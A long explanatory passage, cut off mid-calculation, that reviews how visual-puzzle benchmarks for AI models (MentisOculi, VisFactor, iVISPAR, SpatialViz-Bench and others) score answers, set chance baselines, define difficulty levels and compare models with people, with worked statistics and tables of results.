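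In *Vis2State* (2026), a model turns a puzzle picture into an explicit list of positions, checks the list, and runs a search program on it. On a task where the player pushes a box to a flag, accuracy rose from 57% to 100%. In one example, the model without these steps put the flag in the wrong place and proposed pushing the box down twice. This was impossible because the player would have to stand above the box, where there was a wall. With the positions written out, the search found the four-push solution. Both better reading of the picture and exact search improved accuracy, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

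A model that can run code won't necessarily use it to search for a solution. When Zeller and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a Python tool for Rush Hour, its score didn't meaningfully improve, and it mostly used the tool to crop and resize the picture. They used a low reasoning setting, so a model that worked longer might have written a search program. That program would still have needed accurate positions, which are easy to get from a grid puzzle but difficult to get with the tilted cars.

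### One move at a time

In MentisOculi, the model sees one picture and has to give the complete list of moves. *iVISPAR* (Mayer, Ballout and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model make one move, see the result and choose again.

The main puzzle is a looser version of sliding tiles. Between 2 and 11 objects, such as a red cube or a green cylinder, stand on a 4×4 board. The model gets the current board, the goal, its previous move and an earlier state of the board, and replies with an instruction such as "move green cylinder left". The game ends when the board matches the goal or after 20 moves. A program finds the shortest solution with A*, a variant of breadth-first search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which boards to explore first.

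This puzzle needs less planning than ordinary sliding tiles, because a 4×4 board with 11 objects has five empty squares. If nothing is in the way, the solver can move each object straight to its place, and the length of the shortest solution is the sum of the objects' distances from their places. In a tile puzzle with one blank, the solver often has to move a tile away from where it belongs to let another one through.

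Each model played 300 games in each of three formats: a three-dimensional view of the board, a flat picture and text. These are the percentages of games that the models completed in the February 2025 version of *iVISPAR*:

| Model | 3D picture | Flat picture | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.67 | 89.67 | 45.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.67 | 47.33 | 21.33 |
| GPT-4o | 9.33 | 37.33 | 6.00 |
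| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.67 | 9.42 | 19.33 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.67 | 1.33 | 22.67 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.67 | 1.67 | 15.33 |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that models do better with flat pictures than with text, which is true on average, but only the three closed models follow this pattern. The three open models did best with text and almost always failed with pictures, probably because they couldn't read the board reliably. All six models are from 2024, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how current models perform.

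The results for the closed models are more surprising. Text gives the positions exactly, yet GPT-4o completed only 6% of the games with text, compared with 37% with the flat picture, so reading the picture was not its only obstacle. Mayer and colleagues suggest that these models had training on two-dimensional spatial tasks. They also found that performance with pictures fell as the number of objects grew. With text, the number of objects made little difference, but the models struggled with long solutions.

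The flat picture is also easy to turn into text. In one sample of reasoning, a model wrote that the green cylinder was at d2 and needed to be at c2, then moved it left. A model could therefore score well on the flat boards by copying the grid into text, which the tilted cars in MentisOculi are meant to prevent.

Feedback after each move changes what a score means. A model that picks the right move 90% of the time will get a five-move solution fully right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if it has to give all the moves at once. If it sees the board after every move and can undo a mistake with its next one, it will finish the same puzzle within 20 moves more than 99% of the time. Only the score without feedback falls steeply as solutions get longer.

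Feedback also makes illegal moves less damaging. In iVISPAR, trying to push an object into an occupied square uses up one of the player's 20 moves, but the player can tell from the unchanged board that something went wrong. In MentisOculi, a list of moves that contains an illegal one counts as a wrong answer.

Most importantly, a model that gets a new picture after every move doesn't have to imagine the result. It can compare the current board with the goal and make any move that brings the two closer. That is a reasonable test for a robot with a camera, which can look again after each action, but it doesn't test the mental imagery that Zeller and colleagues set out to study. Even with new pictures, the models in the three-dimensional tests often made legal moves that took them further from the goal, which suggests they had trouble predicting what a single move would do.

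## How answers are scored and what counts as chance

Showing a model the board after each move can raise its score without any change in the model. The way answers are marked can also raise the score, and the choice of baseline can make the same score look better. A score of 35% is a good result if guessing would score 3%, but barely better than chance if guessing would score 33%.

### Marking an answer

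The simplest method is to compare the answer with a stored key, as MentisOculi does for paper folding. This takes little effort and no judgment, but a right answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. In VisFactor, Yuan and colleagues reduce that risk by treating "t", "y", "1", "true" and "yes" as the same answer. In two tests where the solver names a partly hidden object, they accept several names for it.

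The answer to a form board puzzle is a set of letters, and MentisOculi gives a point only for the exact set. If the right answer is A, B, C and D, a model that answers A, B and C scores zero, as does one that answers only E. This suits the puzzle, since an outline with a gap isn't filled, but it hides how close the model came. Giving credit for each piece sorted correctly would show this, but tossing a coin for each piece would then score 50% on average.

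A simulator checks answers to the hinge-folding, sliding and Rush Hour puzzles and accepts any working solution, but the rules differ between puzzles. In hinge folding and the sliding puzzle, the final position must be the goal. In Rush Hour, Zeller and colleagues accept any answer that gets the red car out at some point. An illegal move or a letter that belongs to no vehicle makes the whole answer wrong, even if the earlier moves were good.

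Because video models don't list moves, Zeller and colleagues wrote a program that follows each car from frame to frame by its colour, turns the motion into a list of moves and runs the list through the simulator. The program ignores small distortions but rejects a video in which new objects appear. It records only the first move of each vehicle, so it can't credit a solution in which one car has to move twice. Neither Veo 3.1 nor Wan 2.6, a video model from Alibaba, beat chance at any level. The program's flaw can't explain their failures on level 1 items, which need a single move.

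Geometric checks allow partial credit, which helps compare models that all fail. However, an answer can earn credit for overlap even if its pieces are deformed, as happened with the tangrams. Liu and colleagues also asked three experts to rate how close the wrong answers came to a real solution. Gemini 3 Pro's answers averaged 4.2 out of 5 and GPT-5.2's averaged 1.5.

### What a guesser would score

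A chance score is the score expected from a particular way of guessing, so it depends on what the guesser knows. The form board's chance score of 1 in 31 is for someone who picks any selection of pieces at random. A guesser who knew that the solution had two pieces would choose from ten pairs and have a chance score of 1 in 10.

For hinge folding, Zeller and colleagues assume the guesser knows how many hinges to turn, which seems fair because the hinges are visible in the picture. The chance score is then (1/3)ⁿ for n hinges, which falls from 33% for one hinge to 0.4% for five.

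The two planning puzzles have no fixed list of answers, so Zeller and colleagues define chance as the probability that a random sequence of six moves reaches the goal at any point. At the easy levels, this is much higher than the probability of guessing the right move once.

Suppose a parking lot has six vehicles and the red car can already drive straight out. One of the 12 possible moves solves the puzzle, so a single random move succeeds 8% of the time. Six random moves succeed 41% of the time (1 − (11/12)⁶), or slightly less, because another car may slide into the red car's lane.

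The sliding puzzle can be worked out exactly if every legal move is equally likely. Suppose that the blank belongs in the centre of a 3×3 board and is one move away, in the middle of an edge. It has three legal moves:

- It returns to the centre on the first move with probability 1/3.
- It goes to a corner, comes back and then returns to the centre with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- It takes a longer detour and arrives on the fifth move with probability 1/18.

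These probabilities add up to 1/2, so a random six-move sequence reaches the finished picture at some point half the time. A single random move finishes it a third of the time. At level 5, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

### Falling below chance

Some models scored below chance on MentisOculi. Zeller and colleagues say this was mainly because the models stopped before using all six allowed moves, rather than because they were wrong about what each move does.

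The comparison favors the random guesser. Models are told to give the "minimal" sequence of moves in Rush Hour and the "shortest" one in the sliding puzzle, with no mention of six moves. In the lot with six vehicles, a model that has no idea how to free the red car and names one move at random will score 8%, while the random guesser scores 41% because it has six tries.

A model with some real ability can still score below the "chance" line. If it solves a quarter of these one-move lots and names a single random move for the rest, it will score 25% + 75% × 8% = 31%, about ten points below that line.

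In the sliding puzzle, random guesses and models are also scored by different rules. A random guess gets credit for passing through the finished picture, but a model must stop there. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each move shifts the blank to a square of the other colour, so after six moves it is back on its starting colour. On a board that is one, three or five moves from the goal, the blank needs to end on the other colour. Under the models' rule, random six-move sequences would therefore score 0% at levels 1, 3 and 5, compared with 50% on the level 1 example above.

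It would be fairer to give the random guesser as many moves as the model used on each item and score both the same way. This would also remove the advantage that long answers have in Rush Hour. Twenty random moves would free an unblocked red car about 80% of the time, so a model that ignored the request for a minimal solution could do well at level 1 if the script set no limit on length.

The instructions may also lower scores directly. Any valid solution counts, but a model that tries to find the shortest one has a harder problem. The Rush Hour instructions say that any valid sequence counts if there are several. The sliding-puzzle instructions don't, and they tell the model that "small mistakes are acceptable", although a single wrong move makes the answer score zero. Wording is probably not the main reason for the low scores, at least in Rush Hour, where Zeller and colleagues tried 57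 versions of the instructions and none beat the original.

### Several questions for one point

Yes-or-no questions are easy to mark, but a coin toss gets half of them right. VisFactor's rule for paper folding, which gives a point only if all five answers are right, is one of several versions that Yuan and colleagues use to lower the chance score:

| Kind of test | What must be right together | Chance score |
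|---|---|---|
| Five options, as in paper folding | One yes-or-no question per option | 3.1% |
| Card rotation | Eight judgments about the same card | 0.4% |
| Cube comparison and two memory tests | A statement, its opposite, and both with the objects swapped | 6.3% |
| Shortest route on a map | The route in both directions | 1.0% |
| Folding a flat pattern into a solid | One matching edge and two yes-or-no questions | 3.7% |

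Across all 20 tests, the average chance score falls from 22.47% to 2.89%, and no test is above 6.25%.

These figures are for a guesser who says "yes" at random half the time. In paper folding, only one sheet in five is right. A guesser who knew this and said "yes" a fifth of the time would get all five answers right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, compared with 3% for saying "yes" half the time and 20% for an ordinary five-way choice.

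The rule is best at catching models that give the same answer whatever the picture shows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same label to a statement and its opposite every time in the cube comparison test and in two memory tests. It would have scored about 50% on these tests under ordinary yes-or-no marking, but it scored 0% under VisFactor's. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in the same way on 85% to 90% of the pairs, while a model that answered at random would do so on about half.

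The drawback is that the rule also requires skills unrelated to vision. A model might compare two cubes correctly but misinterpret the statement that one "is not any view of" the other. People don't seem to have this problem, since the students scored 98.3% on the cube test under the same rule.

The rule also magnifies small error rates. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Even at 95% per question, the item score is 77%.

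Errors need not be independent, though. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, its item score could be anything from 0% to 80%. The score is 80% if the model answers every question correctly on four items out of five and every question wrongly on the fifth. It is 0% if the model makes exactly one mistake on every item, as happens when it always answers "no" and one option in five is right.

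Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's errors on the eight questions about each card in a card rotation test are independent. GPT-5.5 got 88% of the single judgments right. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right on 0.88⁸, or about 36%, of the cards, but it did so on 50%. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the eight questions draw on one underlying ability. However, the test has only 20 cards, so GPT-5.5 got 10 cards right when 7.3 were expected. Independent errors would produce 10 or more about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way.

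### Middle scores

On VisFactor's Identical Pictures test, most models scored between 30% and 60%, compared with 91.7% for students and 3.1% for chance. Yuan and colleagues call this a "middle score anomaly", a term from an earlier paper. They argue that a person would either solve such an easy test almost perfectly or fail it completely, and take the models' middling scores as evidence that they lack genuine reasoning.

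Much of the anomaly comes from the marking. If errors are independent, an item score of 30% corresponds to getting 79% of single questions right, 60% corresponds to 90%, and the students' 91.7% corresponds to 98%. A model that compares pictures fairly well but gets one in every five to ten questions wrong will therefore score roughly 30% to 60% on items, without reasoning in any unusual way.

The arithmetic doesn't explain everything. People comparing two simple pictures rarely make a mistake as often as once every five to ten questions, so the models' vision is clearly less reliable. Yuan and colleagues also found that models did well on pictures that are easy to describe in words and badly on visually complex ones. This suggests that models can do some items and not others, which would also produce a middling score.

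A breakdown of the errors could distinguish between the two explanations. GPT-5.5 scored 39.6%. If its errors were independent, it would have made exactly one mistake on about 40% of the items. If it handled some pictures well and guessed on the rest, single mistakes would be less common. The paper gives accuracy on single questions only for card rotation and figure classification, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Accuracy on single questions wouldn't be enough to decide, because a model that always says "no" gets 80% of these questions right.

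### What thirty items can establish

If a model scores 50% on the 30 items that make up a MentisOculi level, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 18 percentage points either way. Its score on an unlimited supply of similar items could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. Pooling all five levels gives 150 items and a margin of about 8 points, but the pooled score no longer shows the level at which the model starts to fail.

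To beat chance at the conventional 5% level, a model needs a score that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time:

| Puzzle | Chance score | Right answers needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge folding, one hinge | 33.3% | 15 |
| Paper folding | 20% | 11 |
| Hinge folding, two hinges | 11.1% | 7 |
| Form board | 3.2% | 4 |
| Hinge folding, five hinges | 0.4% | 2 |

In paper folding, random guessing gives 10 or more correct answers 6.1% of the time and 11 or more 2.6% of the time, so a model needs at least 11 correct answers, or 37%, for its score to count as above chance.

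A score below the threshold for beating chance is weak evidence that a model has no ability. A model with a true score of 35% on paper folding will get the required 11 or more right only about half the time. Zeller and colleagues report that most models didn't reliably beat chance at level 1, which rules out strong performance but not modest ability.

Comparing models takes even more data. If two models each score around 50% on 30 items, a gap of less than about 25 points could be luck. The margin is somewhat smaller when both models answer the same items, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

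### Retries and missing answers

Models sometimes return nothing that a script can read, and researchers must decide how many times to ask again. Zeller and colleagues generally ask up to three times but allow some unified models more attempts, up to fifteen for Emu 3.5. Yuan and colleagues allow three retries and then count the item as a failure.

Retrying a question only when the script can't read the answer doesn't change the chance score. Retrying until the answer is right would raise it greatly, because three random guesses at a five-way choice succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, instead of 20% for one guess. Even when a script retries only unreadable answers, a user who asks once will see more failures than the score suggests.

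Hinge items aren't the only ones missing from Gemini 3 Pro Image's scores for lack of usable images. These are the percentages missing for each puzzle:

| Level | Rush Hour | Sliding puzzle | Paper folding | Hinge folding | Form board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 80 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 23 | 20 | 63 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 33 | 37 | 80 | 17 |
| 5 | 0 | 33 | 40 | 77 | 23 |

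If the model solved three of the six puzzles that remain at hinge level 1, it would score 50%, but its score on all 30 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the missing 24. It would need to solve five of the six to beat the 33% chance score at the 5% significance level. In paper folding at level 5, 18 items remain, and the score needed to beat chance rises from 37% to 44%.

The share of missing answers also rises with the level in paper folding and the form board. If the model tends to drop the items it finds hardest, the scores at the upper levels are too high, and the decline with difficulty looks gentler than it is. Adding back answers without images barely changes the results, which is reassuring about the items themselves but doesn't show how the model would have done if it had drawn on them. Counting missing answers as wrong, as VisFactor does, avoids the problem but mixes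 up two kinds of failure. Reporting both figures would be better.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

A model may get a multiple-choice question right by recognizing an answer that it couldn't have produced. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,400 questions about photographs, on topics such as depth, size and navigation. Each question has one version with four options and one with none.

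The models scored 23 points lower on average without answer options, and people's scores fell by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 64.9%. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5-mini came first without options, while InternVL3.5-72B, an open model that had come first with them, fell behind more than ten others.

Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests alone can overstate practical ability. Most of the drop for models, however, is what simple guessing would produce. If a model knows the answers that it gives correctly without options, and guesses among four options on the rest, its multiple-choice score should be its open score plus a quarter of the remainder:

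| | Open answers | Expected with options | Actual with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.9% | 73.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.9% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| o4-mini | 37.9% | 53.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 23.4% | 42.5% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 9.6% | 32.2% | 31.6% |

The other models tested on both forms scored within about nine points of the expected score. For the average model, guessing accounts for roughly 19 of the 23 points gained on multiple choice. Correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing would therefore remove most of the gap with open questions, but the score would still be too high for a model such as InternVL3.5-72B, which gained 12 points more than guessing can explain.

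People also gained far more from the options than guessing can explain. They may have used the options to rule out answers or to see what the question was asking. Some correct open answers may instead have been marked wrong, which would make the open scores too low.

Marking open answers is a further source of error. Wasi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge them, and it agreed with the majority verdict of human graders 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders agreed with each other about as well. Simulators and stored keys avoid this kind of error, which is a good reason to prefer puzzles whose answers a program can check.

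Training may widen the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. Wasi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 560 of their questions. Its multiple-choice score rose by 11 points and its open-ended score by 1, which they interpret as teaching to the test. The result is hard to trust because the model scored 25.6% with options and 34.4% without them before training, but 41.4% and 12.9% in the main results. Testing on a different subset of the questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

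## Difficulty levels and comparison with people

A score also depends on how hard the items are. Many puzzle benchmarks sort their items into difficulty levels to show where a model starts to fail, and then compare the model's scores with people's. The results can be hard to interpret because items at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty, and groups of people can differ greatly in skill.

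### What a level measures

In MentisOculi, an item's level is the smallest number of steps needed to solve it. A program can count these steps exactly, so their number is easy to control, but other factors also make a puzzle hard.

Two paper-folding items can both be level 3, with three folds each, and still require different amounts of reasoning. In one, narrow strips along three edges fold inward and the punch goes through the middle, where the paper is one layer thick, so the open sheet has a single hole where the punch went in. The solver only has to notice that no strip reaches the middle. In the other, every fold halves the paper, so the punch goes through eight layers and leaves eight holes. A generator that picks creases and punch positions at random can produce both kinds.

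Both parking lots described earlier are also level 3. In the lot with tilted cars, both blocking cars can drive clear from the start, in either order. In the 4×4 lot, A can't get out of the way until B has moved, so the solver has to picture an arrangement that isn't in the image.

On the form board, the number of combinations to search doesn't rise steadily with the level. There are 5 ways to choose one piece out of five, 10 to choose two, 10 to choose three, 5 to choose four and 1 to choose all five.

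The content of the pictures can affect accuracy more than their number. In one VisFactor memory test, the solver sees pictures paired with numbers and must then give the number that went with a picture. Yuan and colleagues found that with 80 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 93% on pictures of ordinary things such as a chair or a fish, but 33% on abstract patterns of lines. With the ordinary pictures, going from 10 pairs to 80 made almost no difference. The models seem to remember names for the pictures, and the line patterns have no obvious names. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy also stayed high with strange scenes such as a horse on the moon.

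The same setting can also greatly affect scores on one test but not on another. Yuan and colleagues made easy, normal and hard versions of several tests by changing the grid size. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the easy version of a hidden-figures test, 25% on the normal version and 6% on the hard version. It scored 100% on all three versions of a copying test.

Image size is a less certain factor. The link between image resolution and correct answers in *11PLUS-BENCH* comes from comparing different items. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about rotation and changes of viewpoint, gave open models the same items with nearly ten times as many pixels and found no systematic gain. Changing the resolution of the same items is the better test of cause, although it offers little evidence about puzzles with finer detail.

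These factors often change together, which makes a falling score hard to interpret. MentisOculi's parking lots tend to have more cars blocking the red one at higher levels, so clutter rises with the number of moves. A picture of five folds has to show more stages than a picture of one fold, and each stage is smaller if the picture stays the same size. The sliding puzzle is better designed in this respect because Zeller and colleagues use the same photographs at every level, so harder photographs can't explain a decline.

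Harder levels can also fail to lower the scores of models that are already guessing on the easy ones. SpatialViz-Bench varies more than the number of steps. Its harder paper-folding items have more folds, a larger grid and more holes, and its harder cross-section items combine three solids and cut them at a slant. Wang and colleagues looked for statistically significant drops in each model's score from one level to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven such drops, while ten of the 27 models had one or none, because they did so badly on the easiest items that their scores could hardly fall further.

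Wang and colleagues' results also show why it is useful to report difficulty levels separately, since an overall score can hide a model's ability on easier items. OpenAI's o1 scored 28.75% overall on rotating three-dimensional objects, about the same as guessing. But o1 was one of only two models that scored significantly lower on the harder items than on the easier ones, and they say that only these two beat chance on the easier items.

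### MentisOculi's scores by level

Zeller and colleagues ran three models on all five puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, and this ranking was largely the same across puzzles. Scores fell fairly smoothly as the difficulty level rose.

At level 1, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably beat chance on any puzzle other than the form board. At level 5, every model was at or below chance on every puzzle. With 30 items per level, guessing would give about six right answers on paper folding, one on the form board and usually none on hinge folding.

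The decline shows that the items get harder on average, and Zeller and colleagues read it as confirmation that their levels work. But the levels are also meant to reveal where a model breaks down, and on four of the five puzzles most of the models had broken down by level 1. Items that need no moves would be more informative for those models, such as asking which cars stand in the red car's way or which tile is out of place.

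### The parking-lot study

Zeller and colleagues compared models with people on only one of the five puzzles, Rush Hour. The participants were five doctoral students, two women and three men, with a mean age of 27. Two had co-written the paper and knew the puzzle well, and the other three were new to it.

Each participant began with seven practice lots and saw the correct answers to the first two. The real lots came in blocks of ten that mixed easy and hard ones, with breaks of any length between blocks. Participants had at most 30 seconds per lot and were told to answer as quickly as possible. They typed their moves as letters, so "AFBB" meant A forward, then B backward. After each answer they learned whether it was right but did not see the solution.

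They solved more than 60% of the lots at level 5. Their scores fell as the level rose, and they differed noticeably from one another only at level 5.

Zeller and colleagues estimated how people would do with less time by counting only the correct answers that arrived before a cutoff. In an invented example, someone sees ten lots and solves five of them, after 4, 7, 9, 14 and 22 seconds. Their score is 50% with the full 30 seconds, 30% with a 10-second cutoff and 10% with a 5-second cutoff. By this method, Gemini 3 Pro performed like people limited to between 5 and 10 seconds.

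That comparison describes Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, not its speed. It probably also understates what people can do in 5 seconds. The participants could take 30 seconds, and answers after the 5-second cutoff got no credit. Someone who knew the limit was 5 seconds would hurry, or at least guess. Typing also takes time. A five-move answer takes ten letters and the Enter key, compared with two letters and Enter for a one-move answer, so a 5-second cutoff leaves little time to look at a level 5 lot.

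Zeller and colleagues defend the small group by saying they wanted an upper bound on human performance, not an average. The participants scored similarly, and the newcomers did about as well as the two authors. Zeller and colleagues take this as a sign that everyone was near the ceiling. They also cite a defence of small samples from psychology, where researchers sometimes test a few people on many trials and treat each person as a repeat of the experiment.

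The study shows that people can solve most of these lots from the picture in under 30 seconds. A handful of people is enough to establish one claim, that the level 5 items are neither broken nor illegible.

Five doctoral students of similar age are too few to show how people in general would do. If five people drawn at random from a population all beat a model, that would justify 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the population would beat it (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). These five weren't drawn at random, and agreement among people so similar is weak evidence of how much others vary.

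The argument about the ceiling also has a weakness, because the time limit may have caused the ceiling. If participants failed level 5 lots mainly by running out of time, their scores would be similar even if their abilities differed. With unlimited time they might have done much better than 60%, so the figure isn't an upper bound on what people can do.

MentisOculi has no human scores for its other four puzzles. Some of them may be hard for people too, since students solved only 58% of the form board items in VisFactor.

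### VisFactor's students and models

Yuan and colleagues recruited 31 university students and gave them the same instructions and scoring rules as the models. The students answered 1,540 questions, covering 20 items from each of the 20 tests, and three students answered each question. Their average score was 78.8%, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.5, the best of the 39 models.

This is a better estimate of ordinary performance than five doctoral students' scores, although university students aren't typical of the population either. Each test's human score comes from 60 attempts, so a score of 63% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Requiring several answers to be right together also lowers the students' scores.

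Most models from before late 2025 scored between 10% and 25%. Scores then rose quickly for some companies but not for others:

| Company | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 21.3% | GPT-5.1, 30.2%; GPT-5.2, 33.6% | GPT-5.5, 55.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.7% |
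| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 10.9% | Qwen3-VL-235B, 20.4% | Qwen3.6 Plus, 38.2% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to companies paying more attention to basic visual skills in 2026. They may be right, but they offer no direct evidence. GPT-5.5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-5.1 overall, but progress was very uneven across tasks. Its score rose from 12.5% to 87.5% on finding the shortest route on a map and from 5% to 50% on card rotation. On identical pictures it rose only from 38.5% to 39.6%, and on one test of recognizing incomplete objects it fell from 20% to 5%.

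Some of Google's 37-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro has little to do with better vision. About 15 of those points come from cube comparison and three visual-memory tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0% and 3% on all four, partly because it often contradicted itself on three of them. A model that stops contradicting itself will score much higher on such tests even if its vision hasn't changed.

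Yuan and colleagues write that people beat models on nearly every test, with one exception, a logic test about categories of objects, but their results contain others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hidden-patterns test, where the students scored 57%, and it also outscored them on paper folding. The students' lead is largest on recognizing incomplete or obscured objects, where they scored between 55% and 77% and neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro got above 17%. The overall average of 78.8% against 55.9% therefore combines tests where the best models are ahead with tests they can hardly do.

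### Response time and reasoning effort

Response time is a second measure of difficulty. It is most useful when people get almost everything right, because accuracy then can't show which items were harder. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, the effect of angle appeared in response times rather than in accuracy.

People scored 91.2% on SpinBench, so their accuracy does little to show which tasks they find harder. Zhang and colleagues compared the time people took on each of 51 kinds of question with the average accuracy of 43 models from 2025 and earlier. Models tended to be less accurate on the questions that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.54. They call this correlation strong and conclude that the same spatial problems are hard for people and models.

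A correlation of −0.54 means that human response time accounts for about 29% of the variation in model accuracy (0.54²). Part of the correlation may come from the number of answer options, which ranges from two to four, rather than from spatial difficulty. People need longer to look through four pictures than two, and a model that guesses is right less often with four options. That alone would link long human times to low model accuracy. Zhang and colleagues could check this by repeating the comparison with the chance-corrected scores they calculated for other purposes.

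Some SpinBench questions were hard for people and models in different ways. In one pair of tasks, the solver sees a person's head before and after a turn and says which way it turned, from either the viewer's perspective or the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time from the viewer's perspective and 17% from the person's own, as if it always used the viewer's. People were right about 62% of the time from the viewer's perspective and 80% from the person's own.

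Models don't have response times in quite the same sense as people, so Zeller and colleagues counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working on an answer. People took longer on higher-level parking lots, but Gemini 3 Pro used no more reasoning tokens at level 5 than at level 3. Zeller and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, don't adjust their effort to the difficulty of a visual problem.

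The evidence for this claim is mixed. Part of the rise in people's response times comes from typing. Zeller and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Pro's token use followed people's response times less closely than that of the other text-only models (R² = 0.68, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), so the claim applies better to Gemini 3 Pro than to models in general. The closest fit, 0.99, came from a Google model that received correct pictures of the intermediate steps. Higher-level items come with more of these pictures, which could raise the token count by itself.

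Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores on the hardest lots even though its effort matched people's poorly, so matching human effort isn't a sign of ability. Extra effort doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on Rush Hour at a high reasoning setting as at a low one, with almost no change in accuracy, but its VisFactor scores rose substantially with more effort. One explanation is that extra reasoning helps only when the model has read the picture well enough. That would fit Rush Hour, where GPT-5.1 had trouble finding even a single valid move from the picture.

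Yuan and colleagues also found that three older OpenAI models were less accurate on the items where they wrote more, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.35. This doesn't show that writing more caused the errors, because a model may write more about harder items. Their test of GPT-5.1 avoided that problem by varying the effort on the same items.

### Which people, how long and with what practice

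Whether a model is "below human" depends first on which people it is compared with. Wang and colleagues tested eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science, chosen for their strong spatial reasoning, who scored 82.46% on a subset of 72 SpatialViz-Bench problems. These students scored 94% on that benchmark's paper-folding task, while the students tested on VisFactor's version scored 63%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the VisFactor version, above the VisFactor students but below the SpatialViz-Bench students. The two tests differ in items, scoring and participants, so neither student score is a general human score for paper folding.

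Time limits and aids also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues gave people unlimited time but no scratch paper, and consider this a fair match for how they tested the models. But a model that writes out its reasoning can refer back to it, which is similar to having scratch paper. In the parking-lot study, only the people had a time limit.

The participants in the parking-lot study also got practice and feedback, while the models in the main comparison saw only the instructions and the puzzle. Zeller and colleagues separately trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 1,000 lots, 200 for each level, using a method called Mirage that lets a model insert picture-like vectors between its words as it reasons. The trained model came close to people at level 2 and beat the untrained models at levels 2 and 3, but by level 5 it had dropped to near chance. Its gains may come from the training, the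 inserted vectors or both.

The published gaps between models and people on these puzzles are best read as gaps at the time of testing, because model scores can change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes on its SpatialViz-Bench page that people score about 82% and that "current models remain far lower". Its results come from the paper by Wang and colleagues, in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 44.66%. Google's top score on VisFactor more than tripled in the two model generations after Gemini 2.5 Pro. MentisOculi's main results come from models released in 2025, and the newest model tested on VisFactor is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Newer models did badly on PolyComp in July 2026, but Patel had deliberately kept problems that were hard for GPT-5.5.

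## What a low score can show

When a model scores far below people on these puzzles, it is tempting to conclude that it can't reason about space. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The model fails most of the puzzles.
2. A model that could reason about space would solve most of them.
3. So the model can't reason about space.

The first premise is usually safe, apart from the problem of small samples. The second is doubtful, because a puzzle demands more than spatial reasoning. Take the parking lot with the tilted cars, where the solution is "B forward, C forward, R backward". Suppose a model answers "B backward, C forward, R backward" and scores zero. Any of these could be the reason:

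- It overlooked car E, or thought the gap between E and B was wider than it is.
- It misread the arrow on B, and "backward" was its name for the right move.
- It didn't take in the rule that a vehicle stops when it touches another.
- It drew the lot after the first move and put B in the wrong place.

A model can also find the right moves but write them in a form that the scoring script can't read. The score is zero whatever the reason for the failure. It shows that this model, with these instructions and settings, doesn't give correct, readable answers to these items from the picture. That may be enough for someone choosing a model for a similar job, but a claim about the model's spatial reasoning requires knowing why it failed.

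To find out why a model scores low, researchers do part of the task for it and see whether its score rises. A rise is good evidence that this part was holding the model back, but the lack of a rise is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model reads 30% of the puzzle pictures correctly and, when it does, finds the right moves 10% of the time. It solves 3% of the puzzles. If researchers did the reading for it, it would solve 10%, which on a 30-puzzle test means three right answers instead of about one. That difference would look like chance, even though the model was misreading most of the pictures.

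### Coordinates in place of the picture

In a transcription test, the model gets an exact text description of the puzzle instead of the picture. Zeller and colleagues wrote a description for Rush Hour that gives the size of the lot, the position of the exit, and each vehicle's centre, length, width, angle and forward direction.

With these numbers a solver can replace looking with arithmetic. Car B has its centre at x = 4.51 and, because of its tilt, reaches 1.09 units to either side (1.00 × cos 30° + 0.45 × sin 30°). Each unit it drives forward takes it 0.87 units to the right. The red car needs the lane clear up to x = 4.96, so B has to drive a distance d for which

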